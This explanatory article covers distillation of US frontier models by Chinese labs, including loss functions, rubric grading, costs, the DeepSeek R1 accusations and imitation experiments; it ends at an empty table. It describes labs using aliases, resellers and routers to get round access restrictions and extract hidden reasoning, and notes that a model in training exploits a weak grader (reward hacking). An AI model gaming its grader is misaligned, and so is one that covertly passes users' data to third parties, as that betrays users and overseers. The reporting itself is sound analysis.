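# Chinese AI labs' reliance on US frontier models for coding, research assistance and distillation

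## What a developer gains from a rival's model

Chinese AI developers compete with American ones and also use their products. Their engineers write software with American coding agents, and their researchers hand parts of experiments to American models. By American accounts, several of their labs have also trained their own models on answers collected from American ones. This is a kind of distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). It became a public dispute in January 2025, when accusations followed the Chinese lab DeepSeek's release of its R1 model. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by the American company Anthropic, named seven Chinese labs in September 2026, and a US clampdown followed that autumn. Most of the evidence comes from the US government and from companies that compete with the accused, and outsiders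 can check little of it.

Frontier models are the most capable models of their time. Anthropic sells the Claude family. Its *Claude Fable 5.2* describes the model of that name as the strongest on general sale, with the cheaper Opus models a tier below. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, recommends GPT-6.2 Astra for demanding work and GPT-6.2 Sol for everyday coding. Google's current family is Gemini 4.

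DeepSeek became widely known with R1. Alibaba, the e-commerce group, develops the Qwen models at its Tongyi Lab. Moonshot AI makes Kimi, and Zhipu, which trades abroad as Z.ai, makes GLM. MiniMax's models share the company's name. Xiaomi, better known for phones, makes MiMo. SenseTime moved into language models from image recognition. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, makes Doubao. Many Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their trained parameters and run them.

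### Three uses, and what ends with access

A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, is a model with tools that let it write, run and correct software over many steps. It makes engineers faster at a low price. A worked example in Anthropic's *Pricing* puts an hour-long session with Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 cents. If access ended, engineers would keep the finished code and switch to the next-best agent they could get, so their loss would depend on how good that substitute was. In Anthropic's published comparison, Fable 5.2 scores 69.9% on FrontierSWE v2, a software-engineering test, against 65.5% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 61.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. By that measure, a Chinese team would lose little if it lost access to one of the three suppliers, but losing all three would leave it with Chinese models, and its loss would then be the whole gap between those and the American ones.

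A model used as a research assistant does part of the work of making the next model. It can design and run experiments such as ablations, which remove one component of a system to measure what it contributed. It can also grade outputs and write environments, the sets of tasks and scoring software on which a model trains. Anthropic alleges that Alibaba used Claude to help build training environments and advance research on model architecture, and that SenseTime used it to launch and monitor training runs. When a developer loses access, it can still use the environments already written and the designs that experiments have confirmed, but it needs another way to do new work, including monitoring later training runs.

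A student model keeps what it learned from a teacher model in its own parameters, so it would be no worse if Anthropic closed every account the lab had ever opened. The lab would also keep the teacher's stored answers and could train its next student on them. It would lose only the answers of later teachers. A student trained on Opus 4.6 has learned nothing from Opus 5.5, so the benefit fades about as fast as American labs release better models. Cutting off access to a coding agent slows a rival's engineers the same day, while cutting off access to a teacher affects only training data that the rival has not yet collected.

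One request can serve two of these purposes. The log of a coding session is also an example of how a strong model repairs software, and a developer can train its own model on it. Anthropic says that some services that resell access to American models save their customers' sessions and sell them to labs, so an engineer who uses one to fix a bug may unknowingly supply training data.

### How distillation works

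Distilling a model behind a paid interface takes four steps. The developer first chooses prompts that focus on skills the student model lacks. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) approximates one such prompt, which tells the model to act as an expert data analyst and asks for transparent reasoning. The prompt looks harmless alone, but Anthropic suspects distillation because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times through hundreds of coordinated accounts.

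The developer then collects the teacher's answers, ideally with the reasoning that led to them. The prompts need no answer key, since the teacher supplies the answers. *KD4MT* (2026), a survey of distillation in machine translation, therefore counts the method as a form of data augmentation. Third, the developer filters the answers by running code against tests, comparing the results of calculations, and removing refusals and duplicates. Finally, the developer fine-tunes the student on the remaining answers, adjusting its parameters to make those answers more probable.

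The original method used more than answers. A language model does not directly produce a word; it produces a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, and software then picks one. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, argued that much of what a model has learned lies in the probabilities it gives to wrong answers. An image classifier may give a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is many times greater than its chance of being a carrot. A student that trains on the full set of probabilities picks up these similarities, which a bare label "BMW" leaves out. Write $q(k \mid x)$ for the probability that the teacher gives to token $k$ after the text $x$, and $p_\theta(k \mid x)$ for the student's, where $\theta$ stands for the student's parameters. The classic loss, the quantity that training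 makes as small as possible, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KD}}(\theta) = -\sum_{k=1}^{|V|} q(k \mid x)\,\log p_\theta(k \mid x),$$

where $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. It reaches its minimum when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Hinton and his co-authors also introduced a temperature $T$. A model computes a raw score $z_k$, or logit, for each option and turns the scores into probabilities in proportion to $\exp(z_k/T)$. Raising $T$ above its usual value of 1 flattens the distribution, so that the small probabilities of wrong answers weigh more in training.

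For whole answers, Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, working on translation, wrote down the corresponding loss over every answer $y$ that the teacher might give:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{seq}}(\theta) = -\sum_{y} q(y \mid x)\,\log p_\theta(y \mid x).$$

Nobody can compute this sum, because the number of possible answers grows exponentially with their length. Kim and Rush replaced it with a single term. They took one answer $\hat y$, the most probable that a search of the teacher's outputs could find, and trained the student to make it likely:

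$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}(\theta) = -\log p_\theta(\hat y \mid x) = -\sum_{j} \log p_\theta(\hat y_j \mid x, \hat y_{<j}).$$

Here $\hat y_j$ is the $j$-th token of the answer and $\hat y_{<j}$ is everything before it. The formula no longer includes the teacher's probabilities, only its text. In the English–German experiment, the chosen answer carried on average about 1.3% of the teacher's total probability when the search kept a single candidate. Training on the teacher's text still beat the token-by-token method on that language pair and roughly matched it on Thai–English.

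A developer who trains on a teacher's text gets the same kind of information as the classic loss provides, but pays more per unit of it. Suppose the teacher gives three possible next tokens the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The classic loss gives the student all three numbers at once, while one text answer gives it a single token, usually the most likely one. If the developer asks the same question a thousand times, the counts will be near 700, 200 and 100, which is almost the same information at a thousand times the price. Kim and Rush note that, more generally, the text loss averaged over answers sampled from the teacher equals the full sequence loss.

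An outside developer has to use the text version because the paid interface delivers text. *SODA* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the parameters, internal states and probabilities of a model such as GPT-5 or Claude as strictly inaccessible to a customer. But OpenAI's programming reference page, *Create chat completion*, still lists an option that returns the log probabilities of output tokens, with the warning that support for options varies among reasoning models. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quotes the error message that such a request can produce: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models." Even with full access, a rival could have trouble using the classic loss, because in its simple form it compares the two models token by token and so needs a student and a teacher with the same vocabulary, which the text version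 does not.

Withholding a model's token probabilities gives only limited protection against distillation. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, fine-tuned a small Qwen3 model on school mathematics, raising its accuracy from 4.0% to 44.6%, and then tried to transfer the gain to an untuned copy. Training on the few highest scores at each position, which some interfaces reveal, recovered 12% of the gain. Training on the full set of scores recovered 56%, and training on the teacher's written solutions recovered 96%. The comparison somewhat favors the written solutions, because they contained the reasoning, while the scores covered only the wording of the prompts. The student and teacher also began as the same model, unlike a Chinese lab's model and Claude. Still, the experiment suggests that the value to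 a rival lies mainly in the written output, which is what customers pay to receive.

Reasoning traces, the step-by-step text that a model produces before its answer, probably matter so much in the later cases because they give a student model more to learn from. When a student is trained on text, the loss adds up over tokens, so a final answer of "42" teaches it almost nothing, while three pages of working give it a method. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) lists several recent projects that improve a student's reasoning by fine-tuning it on a teacher's traces. American labs now mostly hide or summarise these traces. Anthropic says that summarising makes stolen transcripts less useful for training, and describes Chinese labs trying to extract the originals.

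Chen and colleagues describe two weaknesses of training a student model on a teacher model's text. First, the student trains only on good answers, so nothing in the data marks its habitual mistakes as wrong. Second, during training it continues text that the teacher wrote, but in use it has to continue its own text, where an early mistake can disrupt everything after it. Their remedy is to pair each teacher answer with one the student gave before training, and to train the student to prefer the teacher's. Another remedy is to have a stronger model grade the student's own answers.

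### A model as grader

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a high reward. For mathematics and programming, a short program can compute the reward by comparing the result with a known answer or running tests. No such check exists for medical advice or a research summary. For tasks like these, *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to grade each response against a rubric specific to the prompt.

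*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the arithmetic. Each criterion $k$ in the rubric has a weight $w_k$, positive for something the answer should contain and negative for something it should avoid. The grader returns $g_k = 1$ if the criterion holds for the answer and $g_k = 0$ if it does not. The reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|},$$

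which always lies between 0 and 1. Take a medical question with three criteria: the answer gives the right dose (weight 3), it names the main side effect (weight 2), and it recommends a drug without asking about allergies (weight −1). An answer that gets the dose right, forgets the side effect and does ask about allergies earns (3 + 0 + 1)/6, or about 0.67. In the usual training method the student produces several answers to the same prompt, and the update favours those that scored above the group's average.

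When a rival's model serves as a grader rather than a teacher, the student model trains on its own answers and not on the grader's text, so hiding the grader's reasoning does not stop the practice. Cutting off access can disrupt it, because the student's answers change as it improves and each new batch needs new grades. A lab that loses access to its grader partway through a run has to find another or stop, though it keeps whatever the student has learned by then. It can reduce the disruption by training its own grader beforehand on the grades it has collected.

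A developer may not need the strongest grader. Gunjal and colleagues report that rubrics bring smaller graders closer to the desired judgments and narrow the gap in results between small and large ones. *Judging the Judges* (2026), which puts a panel of graders inside the training loop, cites earlier work in which a panel of smaller models beat a single large one at evaluation. But a model in training will exploit whatever a weak grader misses, which is presumably one reason to use a frontier model instead. Anthropic says that DeepSeek used Claude as a grader, sending it rubric-based tasks that made it "function as a reward model".

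### What a million answers cost

American labs count alleged distillation in exchanges, each consisting of one request to a model and its answer. If a developer wants a million exchanges with answers of 5,000 tokens each, the rival's model has to produce 5 billion tokens. Anthropic charges $20 per million output tokens for Opus 5.5, so the answers would cost $100,000, or $50,000 at the batch rate for customers who can wait. Prompts of 1,000 tokens each would add $4,000 at the standard rate.

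| Model | Price per million output tokens | 5 billion tokens | At the batch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $20 | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 | $25 | $125,000 | $62,500 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $40 | $200,000 | $100,000 |

The table includes the older Opus models because the allegations against Alibaba and Zhipu concern them. Their prices come from Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026), a rate card dated 31 August. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists that model at $50 per million output tokens, so the same order would cost $250,000.

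Grading answers costs less than writing them, because the grader mostly reads and input tokens are cheaper than output tokens. A million answers of 5,000 tokens each from a student model are 5 billion input tokens, which cost $20,000 with Opus 5.5, plus a little for the verdicts if they are short. Agent sessions cost more, since the model also reads files and the results of its own commands. Anthropic's example session has 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens, which comes to 50 cents, or about $500,000 for a million such sessions, before the charge for running time.

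These are list prices, and a Chinese lab that buys through a reseller pays whatever the reseller charges. They also cover only the answers. The lab must already have a capable student model to fine-tune, and it must pay for filtering and training. Anthropic claims that distillation takes a fraction of the cost of independent development. That is plausible for the data, since even a hundred million answers of this length would cost $10 million at the standard Opus 5.5 rate. Experiments are needed to show how much capability a lab gains for that money.

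### Authorised and unauthorised distillation

Most distillation is uncontroversial. Anthropic itself calls the method legitimate and says that frontier labs routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists distillation from a larger model in the same family as a standard type. A lab that owns both models can train the smaller one on the larger one's full output probabilities. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can do the same, provided that its licence allows training on the outputs. OpenAI sells distillation as a product, with a setting that stores a customer's outputs for this purpose.

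Distillation is unauthorised when it breaks the terms set by the teacher model's owner, but the technique is the same either way. Chen and colleagues, whose team includes researchers from LinkedIn and several American universities, trained small Qwen and Llama models on answers from GPT-5-Chat with the same loss that a Chinese lab would use on Claude's. American companies and officials prefer stronger words, such as "illicit", "adversarial" or "malicious". Anthropic defines illicit distillation as a covert, industrial-scale campaign to copy a model's capabilities without authorisation, and says that fake accounts and stolen payment cards typically make it possible. Because that definition requires scale and secrecy as well as a lack of permission, it would not cover a small lab that openly trained on a few thousand Claude answers against Anthropic's terms, even though the lab would be distilling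 without authorisation.

Anthropic separately restricts who may use Claude. It does not offer Claude commercially in China or to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. A Beijing lab would break this rule even if it used Claude only to repair its own software and distilled nothing. An American start-up that trained a competing model on Claude's answers without permission would be distilling Claude, but it would not break this rule.

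Published figures do not always separate these uses. Anthropic's February account of distillation includes grading tasks that the company attributes to DeepSeek, and its September chapter on distillation also covers research help and cleaning training data. A count of exchanges therefore measures the traffic a company attributes to a lab, not all of which was necessarily used to train a student model.

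## DeepSeek: the accusations over R1 and after

DeepSeek is a Hangzhou company controlled by Liang Wenfeng, who also founded the trading firm High-Flyer. It released V3, a general-purpose model, in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. DeepSeek built R1 on the same base as V3 and trained it to reason at length before answering, as OpenAI's o-series models did. The accusations in 2025 were mostly about the possible role of OpenAI's models in R1's development. By September 2026, they also concerned Claude and traffic too recent to have contributed to R1.

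### What the $5.6 million covers

The training cost that made DeepSeek famous comes from its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and is for V3, not R1. DeepSeek added up the hours its processors (GPUs) spent on the official training run and assumed a rental price of $2 per GPU per hour. The processors were H800s, a weaker version of the H100 that Nvidia had designed for China to comply with American export controls.

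| Stage of V3's training | GPU hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer inputs | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

Pre-training took a little under two months on 2,048 H800s. DeepSeek states that the cost total excludes earlier research and trial experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The total is only GPU hours multiplied by a rental price, so it also excludes salaries and anything DeepSeek paid for data. DeepSeek lists the additional cost of training R1 separately.

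Later accounts blurred this. CyberScoop's *House investigation into DeepSeek teases out funding, security realities* gives a rounded $6 million as the cost of R1's final training run. CSIS's *DeepSeek*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, rightly objects to comparing the cost of one run with an American company's whole development budget. But it also lists post-training among the omissions, although the V3 total includes 5,000 hours of it. DeepSeek's resources were much larger than the cost of one run. CyberScoop reports that High-Flyer put at least $420 million into the company, and that the analytics firm SemiAnalysis says DeepSeek has access to about 60,000 Nvidia chips.

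The low cost figure is poor evidence of distillation. About 96% of it is for pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict ordinary text, and a lab that distils usually trains on the teacher model's answers after that stage. Using those answers might have improved V3, but it would hardly have reduced the cost.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper that DeepSeek published with the model and later expanded, describes two models. The first, R1-Zero, started from V3-Base, which is V3 after pre-training alone. DeepSeek went straight to reinforcement learning, without first showing the model anybody's worked solutions. For each question the model wrote 16 answers. A program scored each answer for correctness and for the right format. If $r_i$ is the score of answer $i$, its advantage is

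$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})},$$

and training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and the others less so. Suppose that four of the 16 answers score 1 and the rest score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6.

This loop uses no text from other models. But if all 16 answers are wrong, they get the same score and the model learns nothing from the question, so the method only works on a base model that is sometimes right. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati similarly says in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* that training can move the correct answer to the top if it is already among the base model's 15 or so most likely guesses. On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, the model's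 score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek added four stages to produce R1. The table gives the scores DeepSeek published after each stage on AIME and AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers when it is given general requests.

| Model | What DeepSeek says it trained on | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
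|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Its own attempts, scored by fixed rules | 77.9 | 24.7 |
| Dev1 | Thousands of R1-Zero's solutions, rewritten for readability | 59.0 | 50.1 |
| Dev2 | More attempts of its own, with a reward for keeping to one language | 74.0 | 55.8 |
| Dev3 | About 800,000 example answers | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1 | Its own attempts, scored by rules and by reward models | 79.8 | 87.6 |

DeepSeek could have used an OpenAI model to write, edit or judge training data at any of several points, and the finished weights would not plainly reveal it. For the rewritten solutions, human annotators put some of R1-Zero's reasoning into a conversational style, and a language model that DeepSeek does not name followed their examples to rewrite the rest. V3 then tidied the results. Of the 800,000 examples, an intermediate version of R1 wrote about 600,000 as solutions, which DeepSeek filtered for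 correctness using rules or V3. The other 200,000 covered writing, factual questions and similar tasks, and came partly from V3's fine-tuning data. For the last stage, DeepSeek trained a reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers, using V3 to judge four times which answer in each pair was better.

R1-Zero was already within two points of the final R1 on AIME, so a hidden teacher in the later stages could account for very little of R1's mathematical ability. It could account for much of the improvement in general conversation and some of the improvement in practical coding, where R1-Zero solved 12.2% of a test called Aider-Polyglot and R1 solved 53.3%. This argument holds only if DeepSeek described R1-Zero accurately and V3-Base had not absorbed a teacher's reasoning during pre-training. Outsiders can test part of it, because DeepSeek published V3's weights and anyone with enough computing power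 can apply the same method to them. If reasoning emerges, R1 did not need a teacher, though it might still have had one.

### The accusations of 2025

According to Claims Journal's *DeepSeek Poses ‘Profound’ Security Threat, US House Panel Claims* (2025), Bloomberg reported within days of R1's release that OpenAI and its main partner, Microsoft, were investigating whether somebody had obtained OpenAI's outputs without authorisation. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, told Fox News there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled knowledge from OpenAI's models. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge* repeats the remark but does not describe the evidence.

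On 16 April 2025, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) issued the first official finding, calling it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation. The committee based this on meetings with American industry leaders, who told it they had "high confidence". It wrote that DeepSeek staff had used aliases and bought dozens of accounts through a network of international banking channels.

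The most specific evidence that the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party printed is a passage from an OpenAI letter. OpenAI wrote that DeepSeek employees had got around its safeguards to extract reasoning outputs, and had used its models to grade responses and to filter and transform training data. It also reported seeing reasoning structures and phrases in R1 that matched its own models' behavior. It thought DeepSeek had probably used leading open-source models to write training data too, which would be distillation but would not involve OpenAI's products.

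OpenAI was more careful in this letter than the committee was in its summary. It said that the extracted outputs "can be used" for distillation, but did not claim to have found them in R1's training data, which it could not see. The committee titled its discussion "Potential Unauthorized Distillation", but its summary referred to "stealing from leading U.S. AI models". OpenAI also told the committee that DeepSeek was the first company to deploy a model replicating the o-series. This is equally consistent with DeepSeek having copied those models and with it having been the first rival to get reinforcement learning to work at this scale.

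### Accounts, names and style

Account records are the best of this evidence because they can show who sent requests and how many, though they are less useful for showing why the requests were sent. The V3 report compares DeepSeek's model with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on many tests, and labs normally make such comparisons by having a script send each rival model thousands of prompts. R1's published results also include ArenaHard, a test judged by a version of GPT-4, so DeepSeek openly relied on an OpenAI model to grade responses for at least one purpose.

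Benchmarking would not explain the filtering and transforming of training data, or very large volumes of prompts. The prompts and their number would settle the matter, but the committee's quotations from OpenAI's letter include neither. The aliases are weaker evidence than they seem, because OpenAI does not offer its services in China, and an engineer in Hangzhou who wanted ChatGPT to fix a bug also had a reason to use one.

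Soon after V3's release, users posted conversations in which it called itself ChatGPT. This is weak evidence that DeepSeek distilled ChatGPT, though many people took it as a confession. A language model has no record of its origins, so when asked its name it gives whatever answer its training made likely. By 2024 the web was full of text in which an AI assistant introduced itself as ChatGPT, and a model could pick up the habit from those pages without its developer ever querying OpenAI's models. A truthful answer would be no better as evidence of innocence, because developers train their models on what to call themselves. DeepSeek lists "self-cognition" among the subjects of R1's fine-tuning data, and a lab that had distilled ChatGPT could use a few such examples to remove the most obvious trace.

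The similarity of style that OpenAI reported in R1 has at least three possible causes besides copying. V3-Base may have picked up OpenAI's phrasing from the web. Models rewarded for correct answers to the same kinds of problem may also develop similar habits. R1-Zero began to write "wait" and reconsider its steps during reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek says nobody had taught it to. DeepSeek also chose part of R1's style, asking for short paragraphs, a conversational tone and reasoning in the first person. Outsiders could not repeat OpenAI's comparison because OpenAI hid most of the o-series models' reasoning from customers.

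OpenAI could learn much more from the comparison by testing both R1-Zero, which DeepSeek says had no fine-tuning examples, and R1, which had about 800,000. DeepSeek has released both models. If the suspicious phrases appear in both, they probably come from pre-training or reinforcement learning, but if they appear only in R1, the fine-tuning data is the more likely source.

### DeepSeek's answer

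DeepSeek gave its fullest reply in September 2025, when Nature published a peer-reviewed paper on the model, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the company's researchers told the referees that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI models.

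In the expanded *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek adds that it trained V3-Base only on ordinary web pages and e-books, without synthetic data (text generated by a model for use in training). It concedes that some of the pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", from which the base model may have learned indirectly. It says it did not intentionally include synthetic data from OpenAI in the cooldown, the final part of pre-training, when labs tend to use their best data.

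Both sides agree that some of OpenAI's output reached DeepSeek's models, but they disagree about whether DeepSeek deliberately collected it. DeepSeek does not say how many web pages contained such output. It says the same data included a large amount of mathematics and code, so it is unclear how much those pages helped R1-Zero's first guesses. But because OpenAI hid the o-series models' reasoning, answers that people copied onto web pages would mostly have contained finished solutions, not the long reasoning that made those models distinctive.

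The denial is also narrower than the accusation. It concerns reasoning examples from OpenAI and does not cover Claude or Gemini. It also does not directly address OpenAI's claim about grading and filtering, although the paper names V3 as the judge at several stages and V2.5, an older DeepSeek model, as the writer of test cases for programming problems. Both companies' statements could be true, since employees might have extracted OpenAI's reasoning for an experiment or another model and never used it in R1.

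Nobody outside DeepSeek can settle this, because the company has not published the training data. A commentary in Discover Artificial Intelligence criticises the Nature paper for opaque disclosure of this data, as the commentator explains in *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, which compiles the company's disclosures, records that DeepSeek obtains proprietary datasets from outside suppliers under signed agreements. If a supplier had used ChatGPT to write part of what it sold, DeepSeek could have trained on OpenAI's output without sending OpenAI any requests.

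OpenAI renewed its accusation on 12 February 2026, in a memo to the House committee, and Anthropic made public its own allegations about Claude the same month. The News quotes OpenAI as saying that DeepSeek employees had developed code to obtain outputs "for distillation", a purpose the 2025 letter had not stated outright. OpenAI said that accounts linked to these employees had reached its models through third-party routers that hid where the requests came from. DeepSeek and High-Flyer did not immediately respond to Reuters. In the Taipei Times (2026), John Moolenaar, the committee's chairman, stated the older accusation as fact, saying that Chinese companies had "ripped off OpenAI to build DeepSeek".

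### The dates in the US advisory

In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, a joint warning about six Chinese companies. Its unusually specific entry on DeepSeek says that the company distilled twelve named American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. That claim is inconsistent with the chronology.

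DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025, and kept both names for updated models. V3-0324 came out in March 2025, as *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) notes, followed by R1-0528 on 28 May, V3.1 on 21 August, V3.1-Terminus on 22 September and V3.2 on 1 December. The table compares the alleged teacher models with these dates, allowing a few weeks to collect their answers and train on them.

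| Alleged teacher | Release | First DeepSeek model it could plausibly have helped train |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GPT-4o | March 2023, May 2024 | The original V3 and R1 |
| Claude 3.7 | 24 February 2025 | V3-0324 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview and Flash Preview | April 2025 | R1-0528 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | V3.1 |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | V3.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | V3.1-Terminus |
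| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | V3.1-Terminus |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | V3.2 |

The agencies also list "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", but OpenAI sold no models under those exact names. The agencies may mean GPT-4o mini, released in July 2024, or the mini and nano versions of GPT-4.1, released in April 2025.

At least eight of the twelve models therefore did not exist when DeepSeek released R1, and R1 cannot have been trained on their outputs. Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 also fall outside the agencies' own period, since all three appeared after mid-2025. DeepSeek had already released its last model under the R1 name by the time Sonnet 4.5 came out. Surprisingly, the list includes no o-series model, although OpenAI complained in 2025 that DeepSeek had extracted reasoning and replicated the o-series.

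The most likely explanation is careless drafting. The agencies may have had a list of every American model that DeepSeek was seen querying through 2025 or later, and attached it to a sentence about R1 and V3. If so, "V3" would include V3.1 and V3.2, and only the end date would be wrong. The mismatch does not show that DeepSeek never queried GPT-5 or Claude, and it does not affect OpenAI's account of events before January 2025. But it makes the entry nearly useless as evidence about the original R1, for which it can support at most the use of GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps a mini version. It also somewhat weakens the rest of the entry, because the agencies published no logs or counts for DeepSeek, so readers have to trust that they were careful.

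The agencies also claim that DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure is misleading because it omits the true cost of data acquired through distillation. Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, calls this their sharpest line. Financially, the omission is small. R1's fine-tuning set held 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens, or about 4.3 billion tokens. If, contrary to DeepSeek's account, an American model had written all of it at an assumed price of $50 per million tokens, the set would have cost about $215,000. If DeepSeek had discarded nine answers for each one it kept, the cost would have been about $2.2 million. That is significant next to $5.6 million, but the earlier experiments, staff and chips that the V3 figure also omits must have cost far more.

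The agencies may instead have meant the amount American companies spent building the teacher models. That amount would be huge, but no lab includes another company's research in the cost of its own training run.

### Claude behind DeepSeek's name

Anthropic published its own findings the same month, covering a much later period. It attributes more than 12.1 million exchanges to DeepSeek over 14 days in July 2026, or about 864,000 a day. That daily figure is slightly larger than the number of examples in R1's entire fine-tuning set. Exchanges and examples are not equivalent units, since a coding agent can make dozens of requests during one task. Even so, benchmarking could not plausibly account for this volume.

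Some of the requests came from DeepSeek's own customers. Anthropic says DeepSeek identified people who were using its models through coding tools such as Claude Code and OpenCode, and passed some of their requests to Claude Opus without telling them. One user worked at a Chinese technology company and was analysing internal documents, including the full specifications of a flagship AI program. Another handled data from an agency tied to Russia's Ministry of Defence, and the relayed requests exposed working passwords for a government database. Other relayed requests came from engineers building a case-management system for a Chinese city's police.

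Relaying gives a developer real tasks from working programmers, each with a strong model's answer attached, which it could not easily invent. Anthropic says DeepSeek collected the exchanges for training and built a system to recover Claude's full reasoning, of which customers normally see only a summary. A company might also pass requests to a rival because it was short of computing power or wanted to impress demanding users. The selection of coding sessions fits Anthropic's explanation better than a general shortage, though it would also fit an attempt to keep programmers happy.

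This is stronger evidence than OpenAI offered in 2025. Anthropic gives a count, a period and a description of how the system worked, and it could read the requests. But it has not published them, and the attribution to DeepSeek is its own. The traffic came through intermediaries that several companies shared. Anthropic found requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi passing through some of the accounts it had linked to Alibaba. A reseller could in principle have advertised DeepSeek and supplied Claude without DeepSeek's knowledge, but a cheating reseller would profit by passing off a cheap model as an expensive one, not the reverse.

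Anthropic does not say which DeepSeek model, if any, trained on this material, though it names three generations of Qwen in Alibaba's case. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much the material improved DeepSeek's models. DeepSeek's statements to Nature's referees do not answer this question, because they concerned R1 and OpenAI and were made ten months before the traffic Anthropic describes.

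## Experiments on how much a model learns from another model's answers

Anthropic's account of the DeepSeek traffic doesn't show how much a lab gains from millions of Claude's answers. Researchers can measure this on a small scale because they choose the teacher model and the data, and can train the same student model with and without that data. The first careful experiments suggested that copying helped very little, but later ones, with longer reasoning and better students, found much larger gains.

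### Style without knowledge

In early 2023 many people in the industry believed that a free model could nearly match ChatGPT after cheap fine-tuning on ChatGPT's answers. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They fine-tuned OpenAI's older GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, and two versions of Meta's LLaMA, with 7 and 13 billion, on up to 150 million tokens of conversations with ChatGPT. About 70 crowd workers then compared these models' answers to 255 prompts with ChatGPT's, without knowing which was which, and rated roughly 70% of the fine-tuned models' answers as equal or better.

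On tests with checkable answers, however, the students did not improve at general knowledge, factual questions or programming, and sometimes got worse. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on Natural Questions, which tests facts of the kind found in Wikipedia. ChatGPT scored 31% on it.

| Training data from ChatGPT | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| About 87,000 general examples | 10 | 15 |
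| About 6,000 examples resembling the test | 22 | 27 |

Training on 6,000 relevant examples closed nearly two-thirds of the larger student model's gap to ChatGPT, while training on more than 14 times as many general examples widened the gap.

The crowd workers had apparently rewarded style. Before fine-tuning, LLaMA produced a list in 13% of the cases where ChatGPT did. After fine-tuning on 150 million tokens, it did so in 81%, close to the 83% rate at which a second ChatGPT answer matched the first. In one example, the fine-tuned model's explanation of a machine-learning method had the same confident layout as ChatGPT's but was completely wrong.

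Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model gets most of its abilities from pre-training and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it to use what it already has. A larger base model improved their results far more than additional ChatGPT data did. They therefore thought imitation could still be useful to a developer with a strong base model of its own. DeepSeek and Alibaba fit that description much better than the people who were fine-tuning LLaMA in 2023.

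### Longer reasoning and stronger students

*DeepSeek-R1* reports that DeepSeek fine-tuned six smaller open models, all from the Qwen and Llama families, on the 800,000 examples it had assembled for R1. This was authorised distillation, since DeepSeek owned the teacher model. DeepSeek also used the R1-Zero method to train a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model for more than 10,000 steps on the model's own attempts at mathematics, programming and science problems. The table shows the results, in percent, of the two ways of training a model of that size.

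| Test | Own reinforcement learning | Distilled from R1 |
|---|---|---|
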